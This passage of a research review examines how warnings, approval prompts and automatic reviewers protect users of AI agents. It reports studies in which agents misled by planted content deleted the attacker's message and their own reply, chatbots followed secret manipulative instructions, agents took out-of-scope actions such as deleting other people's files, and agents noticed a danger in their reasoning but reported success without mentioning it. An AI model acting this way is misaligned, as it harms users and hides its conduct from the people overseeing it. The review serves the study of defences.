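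The attacks worked 98.9 percent of the time in advance tests, so nearly every participant had a successful attack to notice. Most participants were well educated, and about half used AI every day.

Each person saw one of three kinds of warning. An opening notice appeared once at the start. A constant reminder, made up of an icon and a short caution, appeared beside each of the agent's replies. An interrupting alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and people had to acknowledge it before continuing. After each task, people answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's work and, if so, what.

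| Warning | Sensed something wrong | Identified the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 17.2% |

Only 24 percent of the people who received the opening notice reported noticing it, which largely explains why it had so little effect. This doesn't explain why the alert also had little effect, because nobody could continue without responding to it. Most people who saw an alert looked at the agent's work, or at least had a reason to, and still found nothing wrong.

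### Whether there was anything to find

The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others. The table shows how often people sensed something wrong in four of them.

| Task | Opening notice | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Ride comparison | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A German word in an English letter is visible on the page, and a reader can look up a citation. A user would have to get the price from the ride company itself to catch the inflated fare. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to verify.

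The explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing different tasks, not from making the same task easier or harder to check. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15 percent is three people and 50 percent is ten. In the email task, effort may not have been the main obstacle. The agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so even a diligent user would have found little in the mailbox. A warning can't replace that evidence, so a user in that position also needs a record that the agent can't erase.

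### How firm are the figures?

The paper's method section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables list 183 people given the opening notice and 60 given each of the other warnings. Both sets of numbers add up to 303, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers recruited some of the 183 separately, for instance, the groups may have differed in ways other than the warnings they received.

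The abstract reports that 8.6 percent of participants perceived an attack, but this looks like a share of tasks. The group had 183 people, and no whole number of them comes to 8.6 percent, but 47 of their 549 tasks does. The other two rates match 36 and 45 of 180 tasks. Another table classes 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, as perceiving an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. More people therefore noticed an attack than the abstract suggests, although most attacks went unnoticed.

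On these counts, the difference between the opening notice and the alert is too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for each person having done three tasks. The difference between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks in 180, which could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that interrupting people makes them more suspicious than reminding them does.

The study also counted people as noticing an attack if they answered "Unsure", though someone may be unsure about an agent's work for unrelated reasons. The paper describes no tasks in which nothing was wrong, so we can't tell how many people this applies to, or whether the warnings made people better at spotting attacks or just more likely to say that something looked odd. This matters most for the alert, because a person who remembered dismissing it could answer "Yes" for that reason alone. The rise in correct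 identifications from 2.7 to 17.2 percent is better evidence, because people had to describe what had happened. The study also had no group without a warning, so 8.6 percent isn't a true baseline, though it may be close to one if three quarters of the group overlooked the notice.

The questionnaires may have made participants more watchful. In the last question after the cover letter task, participants learned that hidden content had altered one of the letters and rated how serious this was. They rated the severity of all nine attacks, so the other questionnaires presumably disclosed the attacks too. By the second task, participants had therefore learned that these agents could be misled. Ordinary users aren't told this, so they might notice attacks even less often.

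Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3 percent of the time. They gave these ratings after reading about the attack, so they may not have known about the risk while they were working. This weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that there is a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it.

### Did experts do worse?

IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants with every kind of warning, which the paper calls the "Expert's Paradox".

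| Warning | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

In two programming tasks, too, IT professionals noticed a smaller share of the attacks than other people did. The rates were 0 and 8.1 percent in one task, and 9.1 and 13.5 percent in the other. The proposed explanation is that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the process behind it without checking.

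The paper reports no statistical test of this difference. Its percentages correspond to 44 of 357 tasks for the IT professionals and 84 of 552 for everyone else. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would have a probability of about 0.17 under a standard test that combines the three warning groups, and researchers usually want a probability below 0.05. The test also treats each person's three tasks as independent, which makes the evidence for a gap look stronger than it is.

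The two groups also did different mixes of tasks, because the researchers assigned the programming and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. "Expert" meant an expert in IT, so a nurse reviewing the medical report counted as a general user. The figures therefore don't prove that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but they are evidence against the assumption that people who understand computers will easily notice when an agent has been misled.

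Three quarters of the participants felt confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's work, but they noticed attacks about as often as the other participants did.

### Warnings and trust

Li and colleagues found signs that warnings can backfire by reassuring people. At the end of the study, many participants who had missed the attacks said they now trusted AI systems more, especially those who had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional wrote that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Some participants seem to have read the warnings as proof that the system was protecting them.

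The comments show that some people reason this way, but the experiment can't show that the warnings caused the rise in trust. It had no group without warnings, and people who missed an attack had just watched an agent do what looked like good work, which might raise anyone's trust. The paper also argues that people welcome useful interruptions, since those with the alert rated the experience as the most pleasant. But the high rating came from people who had missed the attacks, who gave it 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 from those who had noticed one.

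*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw warnings with people who did not, and found that warnings lowered trust. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful view, such as favouring risky investments. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a notice after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that put emotional, cognitive or social pressure on them. If they clicked on a reply, the software highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

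On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the warnings also rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They were less willing to act on its advice too, but this fell by less than their opinion of the chatbot did. They still went along with the conversation in about 40 percent of their messages and questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent.

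One experiment measured trust in AI generally and the other measured trust in a particular chatbot, so both results could be right. The content of the warning may also matter, because a general caution suggests that somebody is guarding the system, while a tag on a particular sentence casts doubt on the chatbot that wrote it. No experiment has compared the two kinds of warning on the same agent.

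Smith and colleagues could mark the right sentences because their software read the chatbot's plan, which named each tactic before the chatbot used it. Attackers won't supply such a plan. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels hardly agreed with those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. Their result shows what accurate warnings could achieve if somebody could produce them. Because the chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, the experiment can't show how false alarms would affect people's trust in an honest chatbot.

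### Watching an agent at work

A user who watches her agent might notice a problem without any warning. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this using websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. They built 16 sites modelled on popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern, and gave six agents a task to complete on each site.

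OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 traps and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Agents built on Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six. The agents often avoided a trap by luck, for instance because they picked the first reasonable item on the page. Recognising a trap didn't always help. The Claude and DeepSeek agents both noted that the box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. All six models are old by now, so these failures are weak evidence about current products.

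Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. As supervisors, they watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause, and could skip a task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. Averaged over the 16 designs, they avoided the manipulation 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent of the time when supervising. According to the paper, supervision helped with 14 of the designs, but its table shows an improvement for ten, no change for four and a worse result for two.

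Much of the success is due to Operator, since it avoided 11 of the designs in the first test without supervision. The five designs where it had stopped to ask are a better test of the human supervisor.

| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pre-selected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
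| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of these five | 32.8% | 54.0% |
| Average of the other eleven | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Each figure for a single design comes from roughly a dozen people or fewer, so the individual rows are unreliable. Together, the rows suggest that supervision helped even with the hard cases, but that people still failed to stop nearly half of those manipulations.

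Supervisors often avoided a trap without recognising it. Many ended a task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping an agent when it does something unexpected is a sensible rule of thumb, but it wouldn't catch an attack that looks like normal work.

People also saw less when they supervised Operator. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. With so few participants, this difference could be chance, but their comments are consistent with it. Several had looked only at the product that Operator chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". The layout contributed to the problem by showing Operator's plan in one panel and the web page in another. Eight people described switching back and forth and often missing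 actions. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which took their attention away from the page.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that in a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. If this is true more generally, a product can't rely on users to know when to look more closely.

### Before the conversation or during it

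Makers can warn people in advance about tricks they may encounter or alert them when one occurs. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches with 150 people, 30 in each of five groups. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that gave advice but couldn't book or send anything, so the study covers conversations, not actions.

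The chatbot followed a script that made 10 of its 28 replies manipulative. In those replies, it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human memories, slipped in topics nobody had raised, or gave harmful advice. After each one, participants could choose whether to follow its suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tricks beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups had a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate model detected a trick, the dog barked, named the trick and asked a question about the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing.

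| Help | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the time, dismissible | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning at the time, written answer required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning led to a statistically significant drop in compliance relative to no help. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without help picked it, compared with 13 percent of those with the dismissible warning.

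The researchers had expected the compulsory answer to work best because it forces people to think, but it showed no clear benefit. One possible reason is that composing an answer uses up attention that people need for judging the message, though the study didn't measure this. The other kinds of help shouldn't be ruled out yet, because groups of 30 are too small to detect modest effects. The briefings came close to a reliable effect, and the difference between the two kinds of barking dog could be chance.

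People resisted the steering more often than they identified it. Four fifths of the participants flagged no manipulative messages, and the group with the dismissible warning was no more aware of manipulation afterwards than the group without help. A study that only asked people what they had noticed, as Li and colleagues mainly did, could therefore underestimate a warning's effect on behaviour. It could also overestimate the effect, because participants flagged the chatbot's claims of human memories more often than any other trick but still followed 73 percent of the suggestions that came with them.

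The dog was often wrong. In the group with the dismissible warning, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and barked at 4.1 other replies, so about a third of its alerts were false or flagged manipulation that wasn't in the script. The warning still helped, which is encouraging for products that have no access to an attacker's plan. But the published comparison covers only the choices the chatbot was trying to steer, so people may have become more discerning or may have started turning down suggestions in general. Turning down a chatbot's hotel suggestion also has little consequence compared with refusing an agent's actions, and the trip in this experiment was imaginary.

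### What an effective warning needs

The evidence is strongest for the timing of warnings. The warnings that clearly changed what people noticed or did appeared during the task, close to the content they concerned. The opening notice, which is the cheapest for a company to add, did very little.

A warning probably also has to point to something the user can check immediately. The differences between tasks in *Are You Sure?* suggest this, as does the success of highlighting the exact phrase, although Smith and colleagues tested their tags, explanations and summary only as a package. If a newsletter has led an agent to email a user's travel documents to a stranger, "AI can make mistakes" gives her nothing to check. "This address comes from a newsletter you received today and isn't in your contacts" (an invented wording) identifies the problem, and she can verify it in seconds. No experiment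 has yet tested such a warning on the approval prompt of a hijacked agent.

Even the better warnings failed in most cases. People who saw the interrupting alert failed to identify the attack in 83 percent of tasks, and people who saw the dismissible warning still followed more than half of the chatbot's steered suggestions. The two experiments measured different things, but neither warning would be acceptable as the only safeguard on a bank account.

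Conditions outside the laboratory are also less favourable. These participants met an attack in every task or a manipulation in every third reply, and the studies were too short for the habituation that earlier researchers measured over weeks. In ordinary use attacks are probably rare, which makes most alerts false even if the detector is good. Suppose that one agent output in 1,000 results from an attack, and that a detector catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs (all invented figures). In 1,000 outputs it would raise about 0.9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so the share of alerts that are correct would be

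0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 0.08

A user would see about eleven false alarms for every real one, and each false alarm would give her another reason to dismiss the next alert. If the maker can reduce false alarms enough for people to take every alert seriously, the software could often block the action instead of warning the user.

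## Can systems protect people while asking them less?

A product can reduce approval prompts by having software answer some of them for the user, asking one question to cover many steps, using fixed rules to approve actions that no attacker could have caused, or offering a reliable undo that makes some questions unnecessary. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, where companies tried these methods first.

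### A second model in the user's place

Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would also default to it within a week, so auto mode now also affects people who don't program.

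In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, an action goes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer. A quick first pass decides only whether to block and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

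The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or the pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attack. It is told to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user.

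Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. The quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of them, and adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission for more than it covered. A user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

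Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted commands, but the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent, and did no worse in long sessions. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 percent, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. Users protecting their own files might add more.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. In a prompt injection test, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the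 test reveals little about how much protection the reviewer adds.

Anthropic conceded when it introduced auto mode that the feature was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limits that nobody stated

Independent researchers found much higher error rates on harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks in which the user's goal is clear but its limits aren't. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers without saying whose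 files it may delete. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

| Test | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' real work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
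| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

The 70.3 percent covers only actions that reached the reviewer. In the same study, 36.8 percent of all changes bypassed the reviewer because auto mode automatically allows edits inside the project folder. Agents often made such edits when the command they expected to use wasn't available. With these edits included, 81 percent of the out-of-scope actions went ahead. The exemption makes sense for source code, but a consumer agent that can freely edit a folder of photographs would need a different one.

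In the later study, the Codex and Qwen Code reviewers blocked acceptable actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. These differences could be due to chance, but the study did not show that any of the three reviewers could distinguish between the two kinds of action.

The reviewers could hardly have recognized most of the 143 out-of-scope actions, because 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as that the files had to belong to the user and to a particular project. The reviewers then judged the same actions again.

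| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Acceptable actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures come from a repeat run on the same actions, so they differ from those in the first table. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger reviewing model helped much less. It made no improvement in Codex or Qwen Code, and it reduced misses in Claude Code only because the model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

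The sentence came from the answer key, so these results show what reviewers can do when a user states exactly the right limits. In practice, users would have to think of those limits themselves. The woman clearing out newsletters could write "but keep anything about a trip I haven't taken yet", and a reviewer would probably then protect her booking confirmation. But if she had already thought of that risk, she would have little need for the reviewer.

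### Guessing what the user would say

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer permission prompts as they would. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other matters. The researchers then built a model that predicts such decisions from the user's own earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences.

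The model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9 percent for new users with no history, and a history of one to four requests raised it by 10.8 percent. Software like this would therefore make most of its errors in a user's first days with an agent.

When the software guesses wrong, it may withhold something harmless or share something private. The paper reports a precision of 92.8 percent and a recall of 85.2 percent. If we assume these figures describe predictions that the user would share, then participants agreed to share in about 70 percent of cases, and the software would have released about 15 percent of the data they wanted to keep private.

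Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Let c be the chance that a guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of interrupting the user. Guessing is the better choice only if

(1 − c) × L < q

If the model guesses correctly 85.1 percent of the time (c = 0.851), guessing is better than asking only when a wrong guess does less harm than about seven interruptions. When Wu and colleagues had the model answer only where it was confident, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent and the limit rose to about 18 interruptions, but the model left the other cases undecided. Wrongly sharing a food preference with a restaurant falls well within the limit, but wrongly sharing a passport number does not.

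Wu and colleagues also found that participants often allowed too much or too little, so a model that learned to predict their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Fewer participants were willing to have permissions applied automatically when the agent made errors. The study covered only data sharing in imagined situations, so it did not test whether a model can predict when someone wants an agent to delete or buy something.

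*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for comparing ways of involving users. The researchers tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. User input could make the agent considerably safer and more private, and AI help could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case. Simulated users can show how well a design works under a given pattern of answers, including fatigue, but not how common that pattern is among real people.

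An assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule may later apply that rule where it doesn't fit. A user who lets her agent give a courier her address may have meant only this courier, any delivery company, or anyone collecting a parcel. The last reading would also include the stranger whom Meta's Muse sent to a seller's home.

### One question for several steps

An agent may need a dozen tool calls to carry out one decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a new call doesn't need separate approval if it stays within a decision the user has already made. It proposes grouping related operations into one request with clear limits, and reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold. For the airport ride, the user could approve "one car on Friday morning, up to $45", and the agent could then compare companies and rebook after a cancellation without asking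 again.

Some coding agents already ask users to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes Devin, a commercial product that has the user approve its plan at the start and review the code at the end. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions, so people do seem to engage with plans. But an agent may have to depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle. A user might also approve a plan to "delete the newsletters" before anyone knows that a booking confirmation is among them.

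Checkpoints during the task can catch such errors before the agent builds on them. A simple model shows how many are worth having. Suppose a task takes n minutes, the chance of an error along the way is e, and each check costs the user c minutes. With m evenly spaced checks, an error goes unnoticed for n/(2m) minutes on average, so the expected cost is

m × c + e × n / (2m)

In an invented example, a task takes 24 minutes and has an even chance of an error, and each check takes half a minute. With one check at the end, the user loses an average of 6.5 minutes to checking and to work wasted after an error. Checking every minute raises that to about 12 minutes, while three or four evenly spaced checks reduce it to 3.5.

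In the model, users spot every error they are shown, and errors waste only time. Neither assumption holds when one of the steps is a payment. The most useful checkpoint then comes just before the step the user can't undo, wherever that step falls in the task, and a schedule designed only to save time could easily omit that checkpoint.

### Asking only about what the rules can't clear

PRUDENTIA, the design with security labels described earlier, asks the user to approve a consequential action only if that action breaks the information-flow rules. Kolluri and colleagues measure its approval load by counting all the actions in completed tasks that needed a person's consent.

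On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA cut the approval load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, the earlier system it builds on. On WASP, a test for web agents, it needed no approvals because the agent could plan every task without relying on text written by outsiders. An agent that works through an inbox cannot plan this way, because its tasks depend on what outsiders have written.

The approval load leaves out tasks that the agent failed to finish. In most of those tasks, the agent repeatedly tried actions that broke the rules, and the researchers assumed that a person would notice and stop it. Actual users would have seen the prompts from those tasks too, so the measure understates how often they would have been interrupted.

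PRUDENTIA lets users endorse a piece of text but offers no equivalent for private data, such as a way to mark a medical letter as public from now on. Kolluri and colleagues argue that releasing private information depends so much on the situation that users should decide case by case. The system therefore saves the fewest prompts on actions where a wrong answer would expose private information.

### Undoing instead of asking

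Some actions don't need advance approval if the user can easily reverse them. The coding system tested in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back any command that the reviewer blocks and tells the agent why. A reviewer in such a system can, in principle, judge what a command changed instead of guessing its effects from its text. The paper compares this system with YoloFS, which has no reviewer and summarises the changes after each command.

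Undo works well for moving newsletters to a trash folder, but not for sending an email. A mail program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, but after that the recipient may read it, which can't be undone. Undo also requires that somebody notices the mistake in time. The owner of the lost family photographs couldn't see which files Claude Cowork was removing, and a general promise that files are recoverable would have done little for someone who didn't know that any were missing.

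When an agent can't simply undo an action, it may be able to repair some of the damage. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans for accidents such as data exposure. People tended to prefer fast repairs aimed at the immediate problem, even if less thorough. The researchers trained a model on these preferences and used it to choose among an agent's plans for repairing 50 damaged computer systems. Human judges preferred the resulting recoveries to the unaided agent's by 120 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two in three comparisons.

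However, the people who compared the plans agreed only slightly with one another, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One person may want a leaked document taken down quietly, while another may want everybody warned. An agent that repairs damage without asking therefore makes another guess about what its user wants. The study also assumes that something has already detected the harm.

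### Can the agent tell when to ask?

The simplest arrangement would be for an agent to continue routine work and stop when something looks wrong. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The hot tub is at 40 °C according to the booking page, but according to a separate client record, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each page is harmless alone, and nobody is trying to deceive the agent. A careful assistant would notice the conflict and check before confirming.

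The researchers built 600 such tasks, each in several versions. In one version the tub is cool enough to be safe, and in another the user's instruction states the danger. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi made the harmful booking in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned at length first. When the user stated the danger, the rate fell to 1.1 to 22 percent.

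The agents had nearly always opened the relevant page, and many had understood it. The conflict appeared in the model's written reasoning before it confirmed the booking in 81 to 87 percent of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, and in 50 to 69 percent for the other models examined. The agents then reported success without mentioning the problem. Better recognition of danger won't make an agent check with the user unless that recognition affects its actions.

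Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol made the harmful booking in at most 3.6 percent of runs. But in three of the five settings tested for these models, the agents finished only 24 to 66 percent of the safe versions, so they avoided some harmful bookings by failing to finish the task. GPT-6.1-sol with little reasoning had the best combination of results, with 3.6 percent harmful bookings and 83.6 percent of the safe tasks completed, but it would still fail about one in six ordinary requests.

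A separate reviewer might not catch these cases either. Auto mode's reviewer isn't shown the pages an agent has read or the doubts it has written down. Without that information, a reviewer would see a spa booking for Mei Lin as exactly what the user requested. Hiding outside text protects the reviewer against attackers, but also removes the facts it would need to catch such cases.

A further difficulty is that agents that run on a schedule can do harm nobody asked for. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studied personal agents like OpenClaw, which users customise with notes about personality, memory and regular chores, and with add-ons called skills. The researchers' software searched for innocent-looking settings that would lead an agent to do something harmful without being told to, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. It found such settings for 39.2 percent of 1,590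 harmful actions, and for at least one action in 75.1 percent of 473 popular skills.

These figures come from a deliberate search through up to 125 variations in a simulated environment, mostly with one open model, so they don't measure how often agents misbehave. However, the agent acted without waiting for consent more often on regularly scheduled chores than on direct instructions, even though it could still message its user. Users are also less likely to be watching when a scheduled chore runs.

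Ordinary software can stop the agent at fixed points, such as before it books anything for another person, so that the product doesn't have to rely on the agent's judgement. The prompt would still have to show Mei's pregnancy and the water temperature together, or the user would see a routine spa session and approve it.

### Can people be left out?

Wang and colleagues argue that systems can't protect people while asking them less. As of April 2026, they had reviewed 59 papers, 21 widely used agent systems and 26 security add-ons. Of the 21 systems, 15 used approval prompts, 16 let people limit what the agent could reach, and 14 accepted written policies. They found that none used "intent anchoring", in which software infers what the user wants from an ordinary request and checks the agent's actions against that.

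That last count is wrong for at least one product on the survey's list. Claude Code is among the 21 systems, and the reviewer in its auto mode checks whether the user's messages authorise an action. This fits the survey's definition because the user doesn't have to take a separate security step. Ji and colleagues had published their test of auto mode by 4 April, and Anthropic's developer documentation now states that a user's messages count as intent and can lead to an action being allowed. Codex, Qwen Code and Grok Bot also have automatic reviewers, and Chrome has a model that blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal. The survey mainly covers coding and business systems, so it would have missed some of these anyway.

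The count supports only one of five reasons that Wang and colleagues give, and the others need separate answers.

Their first argument is that requests are too imprecise to check actions against, and the 132 actions that broke unstated rules support this. But adding one sentence fixed most of those errors, so a user can supply the missing information before the task without approving every step.

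They also argue that some ambiguities are irreducible because the answer depends on facts about the user that aren't in the request. This is their strongest argument, since even a more capable model would have no record of a phone call between two sisters. It shows that an agent must sometimes ask, but not that it must ask often.

Third, an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool the model that checks it. Keeping outside text away from that model reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. People can be fooled too. In the experiment with the auditor's report, a harmless file name was enough to get many unsafe requests past them.

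Wang and colleagues also argue that a user's direct expression of intent is more reliable than a model's inference. This works for firm limits such as their example, a rule that restricts an agent to one folder, because ordinary software can enforce the rule exactly. It works much less well for approval prompts. People in Anthropic's test approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, while a model's inference stopped most of them.

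Wang and colleagues' last reason is that independent companies have all chosen to keep people involved, which the paper treats as a natural experiment. But adoption shows what companies could build and were willing to ship, not what protected users. If adoption were evidence of protection, the recent move to automatic review would weaken the paper's case.

Supporters of permission prompts accept that current prompts work badly and want researchers to improve them. When critics say that human approval can't keep up with agents, supporters reply that better design made browser warnings effective. But Chrome's redesign worked mainly by steering people towards the safer option, and an agent's prompt seldom has an option that is safer in every case.

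Michael and Roesner also distrust hidden AI judgement and want users to stay in control, but they put more weight on enforcement. They want users to be able to state their wishes with little effort and change them at any time, with fixed software applying them. But getting people to commit themselves is difficult. Yan's participants set most of their rules to "ask", and Yan concludes that rules help only when they settle a meaningful decision in advance. Salerno and colleagues add that a system should keep what an agent may do separate from what the user requested, since an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user never wanted.

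Kolluri and colleagues' narrower claim is easier to defend. They argue that flow control can replace a person's approval only as protection against attackers. If the woman's agent proposes to send her itinerary to her sister, the software can confirm that no newsletter prompted the message and that her sister is allowed to read it, but only the woman knows whether the trip is meant to be a surprise.
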